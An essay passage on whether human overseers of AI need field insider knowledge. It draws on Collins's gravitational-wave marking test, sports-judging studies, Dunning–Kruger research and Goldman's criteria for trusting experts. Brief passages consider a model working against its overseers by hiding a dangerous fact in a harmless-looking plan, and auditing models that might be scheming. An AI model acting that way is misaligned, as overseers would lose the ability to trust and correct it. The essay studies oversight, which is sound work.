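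If the three premises are true, someone with only interactional expertise can catch these errors. To show that this expertise is necessary for overseers as well as sufficient, the organisation must add that nothing easier to acquire provides the same standards. Weber's 1996 paper is some evidence for that, because someone who had read the whole literature would still not have known that physicists ignored the paper.

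### Errors that any careful person can find

Many serious errors can be recognised without knowing a field's unwritten standards. Suppose a model reports that a drug lowers the rate of heart attacks from 4 in 100 to 3 in 100, and calls this a 75% reduction. The reduction is (4 − 3)/4, or 25%. Anyone with a calculator can find the mistake, and a doctor who missed it might prescribe the drug to many people who would gain little. Overseers without medical training can also notice that a conclusion contradicts its premises, or search for a cited trial and discover that it was invented. If a model's errors are mostly of these kinds, its overseers need patience and time more than they need experience in cardiology.

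Fields also write down their standards. Many medical journals ask researchers to follow CONSORT, a checklist of what a report of a randomised trial must contain, such as how the researchers assigned patients to groups. A clerk with the checklist can notice when a report leaves this out, which once took an experienced reader. But the clerk may not be able to tell whether the method was any good, and an expert has to keep the checklist up to date.

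Some wrong answers pass all these checks. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) compared how ChatGPT 5.1, an expert, and a chatbot set up to rely on ten papers from viXra, a website that accepts almost any manuscript, answered six questions about gravitational waves. ChatGPT agreed with the expert. The viXra chatbot answered that detectors had recorded real signals, but that these were not the waves general relativity describes. Two experts scored this answer 2 and 1 out of ten. Yet the answer does not contradict itself, and checking its sources would lead to real papers that support it.

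Checking a textbook would show that this answer is wrong, since the detection of gravitational waves is settled science. The premise is more convincing for questions that specialists still dispute, where you can't look up in a textbook which side is worth considering.

### Collins's marking test

In 2015 Collins ran a test that bears on whether interactional expertise includes a grasp of a field's standards. He had been going to only about one gravitational-wave meeting a year and wanted to know how much his expertise had faded. Sathyaprakash, a physicist at Cardiff, set eight new questions. One was which telescopes astronomers should use if an alert reaches them a day after the event. Another was what it would mean if detectors ran for five years and found nothing.

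Another question was how a detector's sensitivity would change at different frequencies if its laser were ten times as powerful. The extra light reduces the relative shot noise by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, which improves sensitivity at high frequencies. But light also pushes on the mirrors, and the push fluctuates because photons arrive at random. Ten times the power makes this disturbance about 3.2 times larger, and it matters most at low frequencies, so sensitivity there could get worse. Someone who had learned only that more light means less noise would give half the answer, and a marker who knew only that would probably accept it.

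Nine people answered: three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, two social scientists who knew Collins's work on the subject (he calls them "savvy"), and Collins himself. Markers saw the 72 answers in random order and scored each one 4 ("knows GW physics"), 3 ("understands"), 2 ("unconvincing") or 1 ("does not know GW physics"), so each person's total could range from 8 to 32.

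The markers were four other gravitational-wave physicists, two savvy social scientists, two social scientists without that background, and Collins. He later added two physicists from another university, who specialised in theoretical optics and particle physics. The table gives the average total each group awarded. The last column is the gravitational-wave physicists' total minus the savvy social scientists' total.

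| Markers | Gravitational-wave physicists | Astronomers | Savvy social scientists | Collins | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins | 23 | 13 | 11 | 28 | 12 |
| Four gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 17 | 25 | 10 |
| Two savvy social scientists | 27 | 23 | 20 | 27 | 7 |
| Two physicists from other specialties | 22 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 4 |
| Two other social scientists | 19 | 17 | 19 | 20 | 0 |

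Marking resembles oversight more closely than answering does, because an overseer also receives a finished answer and has to decide whether it is good, without writing a better one. Collins argues that recognising a right answer shows understanding nearly as well as giving one.

The savvy social scientists illustrate this best. The specialists gave the social scientists' answers 17 points out of 32, or about 2.1 per answer, barely above "unconvincing". But when the social scientists did the marking, they put the specialists 7 points ahead of their own group, most of the 10-point gap that the specialists found. They could recognise expert answers much better than they could write them. They had more trouble telling the astronomers from the specialists, placing the astronomers only 4 points lower, while the specialists placed them 8 points lower. A good model's plausible mistakes are probably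 more like answers from someone in a neighbouring field, such as an astronomer, than like a social scientist's.

Of the two physicists from other specialties, one found a gap of 7 points and the other found none, so their average of 4 describes neither. Neither did better than the savvy social scientists, which is some evidence against the view of the Physics World reviewer who would rather trust a physicist from another field than a sociologist.

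Collins's gap of 12 does not show that he is a better judge than the specialists. He marked the physicists 4 points lower than the specialists did and the savvy social scientists 6 points lower, and there is no answer key to establish who was right. He wrongly took some points off the physicists, in one case because his knowledge was outdated.

Collins also marked his own answers and gave himself 28, the highest total in the table. He marked them four months after writing them and recognised only two, but people tend to agree with their own answers, and he thinks he was two or three points too generous. The 12-point gap does not include the marks he gave himself. However, he had already answered every question, so he was not judging purely by recognition. The savvy social scientists may have marked their own answers too, since Collins describes only the specialist markers as different people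 from those who answered.

The groups had only two to four people and the eight questions came from a single field, so one careless marker could change the ranking. The markers also rated whether the writer knew the field, not whether the answer was correct. People who know a field usually answer correctly, but a language model can write like a specialist and still be wrong, so the gaps may overstate how well the same markers would catch a model's errors.

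### Whether checking is easier than producing

Many plans for scalable oversight assume that checking work is easier than producing it. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check the answer 83 × 97 with one multiplication. In computer science, NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and many of these problems seem far harder to solve than to check.

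Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, find this encouraging. They add that people can often tell whether an outcome would be good even when they don't know how to bring it about. Other alignment researchers reply that problems belong to NP precisely because their solutions are easy to check, so the theory shows that checking is easier than producing only for problems of that kind.

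These critics also argue that checking an answer can be harder than producing one. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, but Alan Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Defenders answer that an overseer only has to judge the program at hand. If the overseer cannot establish that it stops, they can reject it and ask for a simpler one.

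Rejecting a program because it is hard to follow makes sense when the model can easily supply a simpler one. Otherwise, every sound program the overseer rejects is a false alarm, and an overseer who rejects whatever they cannot follow will probably raise too many false alarms to do better than someone who accepts every answer from an accurate model.

The critics also point out that checking work can require broader knowledge than producing it. A cautious programmer uses only techniques she understands, but whoever checks another person's code has to deal with every technique in it. The problem is extreme in security, where an attacker needs only one weakness and a defender has to find them all. An overseer would be in the defender's position if a model were working against them. The model might know a fact that makes a harmless-looking plan dangerous, and the overseer would have to think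 of that fact without being told.

Formal proofs are the clearest case where checking an answer is easier than producing one. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic, so nobody has to follow the steps. People still have to check that the theorem means what they think it means. In the proof assistant Lean, dividing a number by zero gives zero by convention, so a formula that is meaningless in a textbook can be true in Lean. A reader needs to know the field's language to notice such differences, but does not need to be able to find the proof.

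Good tests come close to letting an overseer check code without being able to write it. To check a program that sorts lists, an overseer can run it on thousands of lists and confirm that each result is in order and contains the original items. But tests reveal only the failures that somebody thought to test for. Establishing that a large program has no security holes is much harder. An overseer who tries to state everything the program should do in a formal language has to produce a specification, which can take as much work as writing the code.

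An overseer who notices that an answer omits the warning about taking ibuprofen with warfarin has already produced part of a complete answer. Research judgement is even harder to check. If a model recommends a line of research that will take two years, the decisive check may be to carry out the research.

Long pieces of work are hard to check unless a test at the end settles whether they succeeded. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and gets each one right with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others. The chance that every step is right is

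0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

About 63% of these 1,000-step runs contain at least one mistake. If a run contains only one, an overseer who reads 50 steps chosen at random has a 5% chance of reading it.

This is a problem for the argument about interactional expertise. Checking is most clearly easier than producing when a proof assistant or a test can do the checking, and catching those errors does not require interactional expertise. The argument depends on people being able to judge omissions and priorities in work they cannot do themselves, which is where the general claim that checking is easier gives it the least support. Better evidence would come from people who judge a skill they do not have.

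### Sports officials with and without the skill

Sport has many such people, and researchers can compare their judgements with slow-motion video. Sports organisations often assume that an official should have played. After one match, the German handball coach Heiner Brand said that only a referee who had played could have seen a certain incident. German dressage requires future judges to have won medals as riders. *The role of embodied cognition in sports officiating* (Pizzera, 2015) reviews the evidence, some of it from Pizzera's own experiments.

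#### Gymnastics

In one of those experiments, 58 judges watched videos of 31 gymnasts performing a skill on the balance beam. Pizzera compared their marks with reference scores that expert judges had set using replays and slow motion. Judges who could do the skill themselves were more accurate than those who could not, and this difference accounted for 26% of the variation in the judges' scores. Adding their years of experience in judging, watching or doing gymnastics did not improve the prediction of those scores.

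Judges who can perform a skill may also differ in other ways from judges who can't, so comparing the two groups cannot prove that performing it made them better judges. In *Embodied Cognition With and Without Mental Representations*, Raab and Araújo (2019) discuss two ways it might. Pizzera suggested that judges use their memory of the movement as extra information. Alternatively, practice may have taught them which parts of the movement to watch. If the second explanation is right, a teacher might be able to show AI overseers where to look even if they have never done the work themselves.

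A later experiment, reported in *Gaze behavior of gymnastics judges* (2018), did not find the same advantage. Researchers tracked the eyes of 35 judges as they marked 21 gymnasts on the vault. Judges with a higher licence marked more accurately than those with a lower one, but judges who could do the vault were no better than those who could not. The judges who could do the vault looked at much the same places as the highly licensed judges, with more attention to the gymnast's feet, so looking where good judges look was evidently not enough to make their marking more accurate.

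*Judging performance in gymnastics*, by Heinen, Vinken and Velentzas, most clearly separates the ability to do something from the ability to judge it. The study compared 23 licensed judges, who had about eight years' experience on average but had never been able to do a handspring on the vault, with 23 sports students who could do it but had never judged. Both groups watched three example vaults with typical scores, then marked 20 others from 0 to 8.

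The judges and the students ranked the vaults very similarly (a correlation of 0.87), but they seem to have judged them in different ways. Specific measurements, such as take-off speed and the angle of contact with the vault, predicted the judges' marks well, while the students' marks tracked how closely the whole movement resembled a model vault.

The students also marked about one point lower on average. If the pass mark were 5 points, the students would have failed some gymnasts whom the judges passed, even though the two groups nearly agreed about who was best. An overseer can likewise be good at judging which answers are better and still reject too many good ones, because accepting or rejecting an answer requires a threshold as well as a ranking.

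Heinen and colleagues had no reference score, so their study measures agreement, not accuracy. It also had no group without either kind of experience, and untrained spectators might have ranked the vaults in much the same order. The judges themselves had done some basic gymnastics. Still, the study is fairly good evidence that trained judges can evaluate a movement they have never been able to perform.

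#### Watching without playing

Watching alone seems to help much less. In *Foul or dive?*, Renden, Kerstens and colleagues (2014) showed four groups clips of football players falling after a possible tackle and asked whether each fall was a foul or a dive. An expert panel had determined the correct answers using replays from several angles.

| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Referees | 72.2% |
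| Skilled players | 72.0% |
| Football fans who used wheelchairs | 61.1% |
| Novices | 57.4% |

Guessing would give about 50%. The fans had watched a lot of football but had little experience of playing it, and according to Pizzera they were not reliably better than the novices. They seem rather like Collins's imagined tennis expert in a wheelchair, but Collins's expert talks at length with players. That difference is important because the study provides evidence about watching and little evidence about conversation.

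Pizzera's review describes a similar pattern in pole vaulting. Judges and athletes were about equally accurate at spotting whether a vaulter had illegally steadied the bar, and spectators were worse. Some of the judges had been vaulters, so we can't tell from the study how much of their skill came from judging and how much from vaulting.

In a study of basketball free throws, players predicted the outcome earlier and more accurately than coaches and sports journalists did, sometimes before the ball had left the thrower's hand. The researchers also used magnetic pulses to measure how readily signals travelled from the brain to the muscles. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way during Human-Human vs. Human-Machine Interactions* recounts that watching throws raised this readiness in all three groups, but only the players showed a greater rise for misses than for successful throws.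 Experience of performing a movement may therefore make people especially sensitive to signs that it is going wrong.

#### Whether doing causes better judgement

Most of these studies compare people who chose different careers, so training experiments are valuable. Casile and Giese taught blindfolded people an unusual way of coordinating their arms. Afterwards they were better at recognising the movement when it was shown as moving dots, although they had never seen it, and those who had learned it best also recognised it best.

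Pizzera and Markus Raab tested a task closer to officiating. For six weeks, one group of football players practised faking fouls, a second group watched them, and a third did neither. The training had no immediate effect on how well the players judged clips of ambiguous fouls, but those who had practised faking were more accurate in a later test. Pizzera nevertheless cites the study in the conclusion as a case where physical training did not improve perception, so it is weak support for either view.

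People who could never have performed an action offer another test. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, studied eight people born with missing or severely shortened arms. They were as good as a comparison group of 27 people at recognising mimed actions such as playing the guitar. But when the actors appeared only as a few moving dots, the eight had more trouble with arm actions than with leg actions, relative to the comparison group.

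Recognising an action is easier than judging its quality, but the pattern may explain some of the conflict among the sports studies. Having done the task could matter most when the evidence is brief or incomplete. A judge sees a vault once at full speed, while an overseer can usually reread an answer. Never having done the work may therefore be a smaller disadvantage when judging written output than when judging sport, and a larger one when watching an agent live.

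The value of each kind of experience also varies by sport. Pizzera and Raab studied 370 German officials and found that years of officiating best predicted performance in handball, ice hockey and trampoline. Having competed also predicted performance in ice hockey and trampoline, while in football years of watching predicted performance better than years of refereeing. The study measured performance using written exams and observers' reports, which are less objective than a video test.

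None of these studies recorded how much officials talked with athletes and coaches. The vault judges had presumably done so for years, which would make them more like interactional experts than the football fans were. Their success fits the claim that people can apply a practice's standards without being able to do it themselves, but their formal training or written scoring code might also explain it.

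### Whether performing and judging are the same skill

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued that, in many intellectual tasks, people need the same skill to perform well and to judge performance. For example, people use the same knowledge to write a grammatical sentence and to recognise one. If this were true everywhere, nobody could reliably catch an error in work they could not do themselves.

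Kruger and Dunning's best-known evidence concerns how people judge themselves. In one test of logical reasoning, the lowest-scoring quarter performed around the 12th percentile but on average placed themselves at the 68th. The researchers' explanation was that a lack of skill makes people perform badly and also keeps them from noticing it. Their less famous finding, and the one most relevant to oversight, is that students who were poor at grammar also graded other people's grammar tests less accurately than skilled students did.

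Critics have focused on the self-ratings. A low score partly reflects bad luck, which does not affect people's estimates of their own ability, so the lowest scorers will seem to overestimate themselves even if they have ordinary insight. People also tend to think they are above average. If everyone guessed that they were at the 65th percentile, someone at the 12th would be 53 points too high and someone at the 88th would be 23 points too low, which looks much like the published pattern.

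Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, add that scores have limits, so people near the bottom have little room to underestimate themselves. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* raises further doubts about how far the effect extends. But *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* cites two of the original experiments and some later work as evidence against a purely statistical explanation.

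In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) tested the double burden more directly by analysing results from 151 students and graduates who solved visual puzzles with two possible answers. One set of 48 puzzles measured each person's skill. On another 90 puzzles, participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. Measuring skill on separate puzzles prevented luck on one set from distorting the comparison with the other.

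The analysis used *d*′, the measure from the street-crossing experiment, to describe how well people told right solutions from wrong ones. A second measure, meta-*d*′, describes how well their confidence distinguished their own right answers from their own wrong ones, on the same scale. The ratio

meta-*d*′ / *d*′

shows how efficiently they used the information they had. A strong solver might score 2 on *d*′ and 1.6 on meta-*d*′, and a weak solver 1 and 0.8. Both have an efficiency of 0.8, but the weak solver's confidence is a poorer guide to which answers are right.

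This is roughly what McIntosh and colleagues found. Meta-*d*′ rose with performance, but efficiency was unrelated to performance. Poor solvers were also less confident than good ones, as they should have been. Differences in insight did not cause the familiar pattern of overestimation, and McIntosh and colleagues conclude that their results refute the double-burden explanation.

Someone choosing overseers can take only limited comfort from that conclusion. Weak solvers still knew less about which answers were correct, even though they were not unusually unaware of their failings. The criticism of self-ratings also does not explain why students who were poor at grammar were worse at grading other people's work.

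For grammar and visual puzzles, the main way to check an answer may be to work it out again. The savvy social scientists in Collins's test could instead draw on what they had learned about how gravitational-wave physicists answer questions. An overseer who must find a wrong step in a derivation is closer to the puzzle solver, while one who must decide whether specialists would take a claim seriously is closer to the social scientists.

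## Judging how far to trust a source, human or machine

People often have to decide whether to believe a claim they cannot check. A patient who gets conflicting advice from two doctors may ask which has treated more cases like hers. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a stranger in the street who states a sophisticated mathematical proposition, and points out that it matters whether the stranger is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old. An overseer who cannot check a model's claims about cardiology might likewise ask how far to trust it on that subject. But people learned to judge speakers by dealing with other humans, and several of their methods fail with language models.

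### Kinds of meta-expertise

Collins and Evans use the term "meta-expertise" for the ability to judge other people's expertise, and their periodic table lists five kinds. Two of them, ubiquitous and local discrimination, require no technical knowledge. Collins and colleagues call these two "transmuted" expertises because they turn a social judgement about whom to trust into a technical one about what is true. The other three usually draw on some understanding of a technical field.

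| Kind | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ubiquitous discrimination | The everyday ability to judge whether someone is credible | Doubting a salesman because of his manner |
| Local discrimination | Knowledge of particular people or institutions | People living near the Sellafield nuclear plant doubted its spokesmen because the plant had been less than open before |
| Technical connoisseurship | Judging results from long familiarity, without having the skill | A householder can tell whether a tiler has laid the tiles properly |
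| Downward discrimination | Recognising people who know less than you do | Someone with a little biology can dismiss the claim that genetically modified crops are radioactive because their developers used radioactive markers |
| Referred expertise | Experience carried over from another field | A manager who has worked with scientists in one field knows when to discount their rivalries in another |

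Collins and colleagues consider ubiquitous discrimination too unreliable to contribute to technical decisions, though there are exceptions. Faking the Moon landing would have required a huge number of people to keep a secret and the Soviet Union to stay silent, so anyone who understands how people behave has good reason to believe the landing was real. Most claims an AI overseer sees can't be judged this way.

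Downward discrimination is more reliable and lets an overseer catch a model's crude mistakes, but it is little help when the model knows more than the overseer. Connoisseurship seems more promising. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a reader's notes on *Rethinking Expertise*, quotes the book's description of connoisseurship as "experience within the conventions of judgment rather than experience of the skill itself". The description also fits the gymnastics judges who could not do a handspring on the vault but ranked the vaults much as trained students did.

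Collins and colleagues later divided referred expertise into two kinds. The manager in the table is judging people and can do that without learning the new field. But a particle physicist who wants to apply technical knowledge to gravitational-wave detection has to understand both fields, which requires at least interactional expertise in the second.

They also describe domain-specific discrimination, a kind of meta-expertise that the original table left out. It is the insider's knowledge of whose claims in a field to take seriously. Scientists need it because experiments alone do not always settle a dispute. If a second laboratory fails to find an effect, the first can reply that the second did the experiment badly. When nobody yet knows the right result, there may be no independent way to tell who did it well, so scientists fall back on what they know about one another.

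Gravitational-wave physicists told Collins that, when judging how far to trust an experimenter, they considered whether they had worked with the person before, the person's past failures, how the person presented results, the size and prestige of the university, and even nationality. Past failures are plausible evidence of unreliability, but judging by nationality looks more like prejudice. An overseer who learned to judge sources the way a field does would probably pick up both habits.

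According to Collins and colleagues, people acquire domain-specific discrimination only by joining a field's conversation, as they gain interactional expertise. If they are right, this is probably the best reason to want overseers with interactional expertise.

### Two papers that physicists ignored

Physicists used this kind of discrimination when they ignored Joe Weber's 1996 paper on gravitational waves. Collins recounts in *Rejecting Knowledge Claims* that Weber's reputation had once been good enough that physicists formally refuted two of his earlier unorthodox claims. One, about the sensitivity of his detectors, threatened LIGO's funding. Neutrino physicists gave the other a fair hearing before they rejected it. By 1996 nobody thought a refutation was worth the effort. An outsider who searched for a rebuttal of the 1996 paper would probably have found none, and might have concluded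 that the paper had survived criticism.

According to Nautilus, Weber's later work "was not totally ignored". That remark is about his work after the mid-1970s in general, so it doesn't contradict Collins's account of the 1996 paper.

Collins studied a second case in more detail. In late 2010 a university physicist, whom he calls John Clapham, sent him a paper from the journal *Progress in Physics*. It argued that LIGO and similar detectors could not work because their light travels through a vacuum, and the effect they are meant to detect would appear only in light travelling through a dielectric, a material that does not conduct electricity. If Clapham was right, an international programme costing around a billion dollars was bound to fail. The paper looked competent, and one gravitational-wave physicist said of its author, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper."

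Collins emailed the paper to a dozen gravitational-wave physicists with a questionnaire, and ten replied. None intended to study it further. Two had heard of the journal, one had heard of Clapham, and none had heard of the paper. Combining their answers with his own knowledge of the field, Collins listed eight reasons for the rejection:

1. Physicists' training directs their attention to some publications and away from others.
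2. Something about the style was wrong.
3. They had never heard of the journal.
4. They had never heard of the author.
5. They had never come across this paper or similar ones by him.
6. He had little record of scientific achievement.
7. The paper and the journal mostly cited the same small group of people.
8. It was a typical attack on relativity, and physicists had stopped taking such attacks seriously long before.

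Only one respondent said he could dismiss the paper on purely technical grounds, because it contradicted calculations he had done years earlier. Collins points out that those calculations rested on the assumptions Clapham was challenging.

The questionnaire asked directly about the journal, the author and related papers, so it may have suggested some of these reasons. The physicists did reach the right conclusion. In 2015 LIGO, whose light travels through a vacuum, detected gravitational waves. But we can't infer from one correct rejection how often such judgements are wrong. Specialists rarely return to papers they have ignored, so nobody knows how often they wrongly dismiss one. One respondent volunteered that he knew about "the risk in missing an unknown Einstein". Another had a folder of about 800 papers he wanted to read but had no time for.

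Collins had been studying these physicists since 1972, but found that he could have used only the last of the eight reasons himself. He had never heard of the journal or of Clapham either, but he did not know which journals and authors a physicist should have heard of. The last reason was still enough for him to guess how the physicists would react. An experienced physicist from another field searched for Clapham online and saw "no obvious red flags". Domain-specific discrimination therefore seems very narrow, and an overseer who has it in cardiology may lack it in oncology.

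Mistakes of this kind can have terrible consequences. In 1999 Thabo Mbeki, the president of South Africa, defended his decision not to supply the drug AZT to pregnant women with HIV. He urged members of parliament to read the "huge volume of literature" on the internet about its dangers. By then few specialists disputed its short-term use in pregnancy, and other countries widely used it to keep mothers from infecting their babies.

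Collins and colleagues think a social scientist familiar with HIV research could have told Mbeki that scientists were no longer debating the issue. They call the ability to make this kind of judgment "sociological discrimination". An overseer who checks a model's answer by searching the web is in much the same position as Mbeki's parliament.

### What a novice can find out about an expert

Goldman asks how a novice with no opinion worth relying on can choose between two experts who disagree. He considers five sources of evidence that the novice can use without settling the disputed question directly: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals and credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

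#### Arguments

Only insiders can check much of an expert's argument. A novice can still notice when one of two experts answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, and Goldman accepts this as a fallible sign that the first has greater expertise. He is more wary of quick, smooth replies, because coaching and practice can produce them without any knowledge.

Fluent writing is even weaker evidence of knowledge when it comes from a language model. P.D. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots* (2025), argues that fluency is often a sign of knowledge in people because the two tend to develop together. Someone who learns to write like a physicist usually picks up some physics. A model learns to produce text that resembles expert writing, so its style is no guide to whether a particular answer is correct.

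Collins (2024) reports in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that when he asked ChatGPT who he was, it produced a convincing list of six books he had supposedly written. One had the wrong date and a mistake in its title, one did not seem to exist, and two were altered versions of other people's books. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but a reader still can't find the remaining ones by looking for bad writing.

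A human expert's prose may also carry information the expert didn't mean to include. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that experts' word choices reflect sensitivities they may not know they have, so knowing that an expert wrote a text is some reason to give it attention. Careful wording in a model's answer is weaker evidence of such sensitivities, because the model may have reproduced the wording without the judgement behind it.

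People usually indicate when they are guessing, but Magnus argues that a chatbot's confident tone has no dependable connection to the claim. Developers can try to fix this by displaying a measure of the model's uncertainty. According to *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), earlier studies found that some ways of displaying uncertainty helped people rely on models appropriately and others did not.

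Unanswered objections may be more useful than style. Debate between models relies on this kind of evidence.

#### Agreement among experts

A second expert's agreement is valuable only if the second expert might have disagreed. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. Let *H* be a claim that expert *X* believes. Learning that *X* believes it multiplies the odds that *H* is true by

P(*X* believes *H* | *H* is true) / P(*X* believes *H* | *H* is false).

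Learning that a second expert, *Y*, agrees multiplies the odds again by

P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is true) / P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is false).

If *Y* is a follower who agrees with *X* whether *X* is right or wrong, the second ratio is 1, so *Y*'s agreement adds no evidence, and neither does the agreement of a thousand such followers.

Suppose yes and no are equally likely to be the correct answer to a question, and a model is right 90% of the time whichever is correct. If it says yes, the odds in favour of yes are 9 to 1. If an equally accurate and fully independent model also says yes, the odds rise to 81 to 1, or about 99%. But if the second model agrees with the first 95% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, the odds rise only to about 14 to 1, or 93%. Models that learned from much of the same text may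 well share errors in this way. Magnus concludes that asking several chatbots, or the same one several times, is little better than asking once.

#### Credentials

Goldman treats a credential as a form of agreement, because established experts certify that the holder has mastered the field's methods and basic facts. Models have benchmark scores and exam results instead. A doctor's exam result helps predict how they would answer questions that were not on the exam, because someone who can answer hard questions about the heart can almost always answer easy ones.

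This inference is less safe for AI. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes AI capabilities as a "jagged frontier", because systems fail at some tasks that people find easy and succeed at some they find hard. A high test score is therefore evidence mainly of how well a system will answer similar questions.

#### Interests and biases

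A novice can sometimes discover that an expert has a reason to mislead. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

A model's developer has commercial interests, and training can give every copy of the model the biases of the people who rated its answers. Goldman worries about a similar problem with human experts. If a whole discipline shares a bias, a novice who seeks a second opinion hears the same bias again.

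The problem is worse if the model itself has aims its developers did not intend. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, asks how human auditors could best check the work of models that might be scheming. An overseer can look up who sponsored a drug trial, but there is no comparable record of a model's aims.

#### Track records

Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best source of evidence about experts. He argues that a novice who cannot judge an expert's present answer may still be able to judge past ones, because many claims become easy to check with time. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone standing in the street there will know. Similarly, people who cannot repair an air conditioner can tell whether a repair worked.

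Of the evidence people use to judge human experts, track record is the most useful for judging a model. An overseer can check whether the model's code ran, whether its forecasts came true and whether the trials it cited exist. But a good record on one task is weaker evidence of skill at a related task for a model than for a person.

Magnus found that in 2023 ChatGPT could explain the argument from inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, well. But it often gave terrible answers about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a closely related idea whose name appears in only a handful of papers. Someone who knew about inductive risk and tested the model on it would have trusted its answers about the thesis too much. Magnus also warns that developers keep changing their models, sometimes between major updates, so a record of past performance may describe a system that no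 longer exists.

A useful record therefore has to be specific to the task and to the version of the model, and it takes many checked answers. If a model is wrong 1% of the time, the chance that it gets 300 answers in a row right is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.

An overseer would need to check about 300 answers and find no mistakes to be reasonably confident that a model's error rate on a task is below 1%. The overseer would have to start again after any update that might have changed the model's performance on that task. Some errors may also go unnoticed. For example, a patient who bleeds after taking ibuprofen with warfarin may not connect the bleeding with an answer that failed to warn about the combination.

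Deciding what counts as the same task takes some expertise. A cardiologist would expect heart drugs to carry different risks in pregnancy, but a novice might assume that a model with a good record on heart drugs will do equally well on heart drugs in pregnancy. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues more generally that it takes expertise to use Goldman's criteria well. This is less of a problem for an organisation than for a lone novice, because the organisation can ask a cardiologist to define the tasks once and let other people keep the records.

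### What written text leaves out

Collins thinks that language models lack domain-specific discrimination because they learn mainly from written text, while experts settle much of what is credible by talking. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) argues that new scientific ideas usually start in conversation among small groups of specialists who trust one another. Papers come later, and most have little influence. If this is right, a model trained on everything written should be good at settled science but much less reliable on new research.

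They give the example of an early type of carbon dioxide laser. In its circuit diagram, a wire connected a heavy capacitor to the top electrode. Anyone working from the diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long for the laser to work. People who had spent time with a successful group mounted the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode, so the wire was short. They could copy this arrangement without knowing why it mattered. Scientists did not widely understand the difference in terms of inductance until later. Inductance is the tendency of a circuit to resist changes in current, and a shorter wire has less of it.

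A model might learn some of the insiders' judgements from written evidence, such as how rarely mainstream papers cite a fringe journal. Collins and Thorne accept this, but say physicists would not want to replace their sense of relevance with such statistics. These statistics would also rule out original ideas, which have few mentions at first.

#### The Monty Hall experiment

The main experiment uses the Monty Hall problem, in which one of three boxes contains a car and the other two contain goats. A contestant chooses box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat. The chance that the car is in A is still 1/3, so the chance that it is in B is 2/3, and a contestant who wants the car should switch.

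In April 2025 Collins and Thorne asked 20 models about a version of the Monty Hall problem played by the survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 advised switching. All ten people whose answers the researchers counted considered that the contestant might now prefer a goat. Someone who wants a goat should keep the box they first chose, which has a 2/3 chance of containing one.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. Collins and Thorne discarded four other human replies, two of them because they gave no reasons. They also explained the original problem and its solution to the human respondents, which may have prompted them to look for differences in the new version. The models are also old by now.

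The interpretation is also hard to test. Collins and Thorne predicted that models would soon deal with the goat problem because people would discuss it and the models would learn from that. They can therefore take a failure as evidence that models lack understanding, and explain a later success by saying that somebody wrote the answer down. To test the interpretation fairly, researchers need problems that nobody has discussed.

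Collins tried something close to this. An earlier version of ChatGPT had failed to notice that a contestant facing glass doors can see the car, but later versions answered correctly, perhaps because people had discussed the example online. Collins then described opaque doors and goats that had defecated on their way in. ChatGPT handled this perfectly, and he and Thorne admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle".

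#### Mathematics

Collins and Thorne go further, claiming that models fail as soon as they face new kinds of questions that the written record does not discuss. Mathematics provided clear counterexamples in 2026. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. It also released a version that the proof assistant Lean can check. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought the proof contained a completely new construction.

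Collins and Thorne allow for some machine discoveries. They expect computers to contribute to "hypernormal" sciences, in which researchers agree so completely about methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. Mathematics partly fits this description, since mathematicians agree about what counts as a proof. But Collins and Thorne also say that hypernormal work does not need creativity, and that does not describe a new construction for a problem that had defeated specialists for years.

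Their narrower claim about credibility still holds. A proof assistant can establish that a proof is correct no matter who produced it, so nobody has to know which mathematicians other mathematicians trust. A reader in 2010 had no comparable way to learn that Clapham's paper should be ignored.

Models' answers about well-known disputes do not test the narrower claim either. Collins and Thorne asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, and every model said no, but the written record overwhelmingly supports that answer. A current model could probably even explain why physicists ignored Weber in 1996, because Collins has written about it so often. A better test would be to ask models which of this month's papers specialists are ignoring, and compare their answers with the specialists' own.

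The gap may also shrink. Collins and Thorne can imagine a model that has access to physicists' conversations and learns from them as Collins did, although they think it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics. Until models have that access, overseers with insider knowledge are likely to be most useful for recent and disputed claims, and much less useful for settled ones.

### Knowing the AI system

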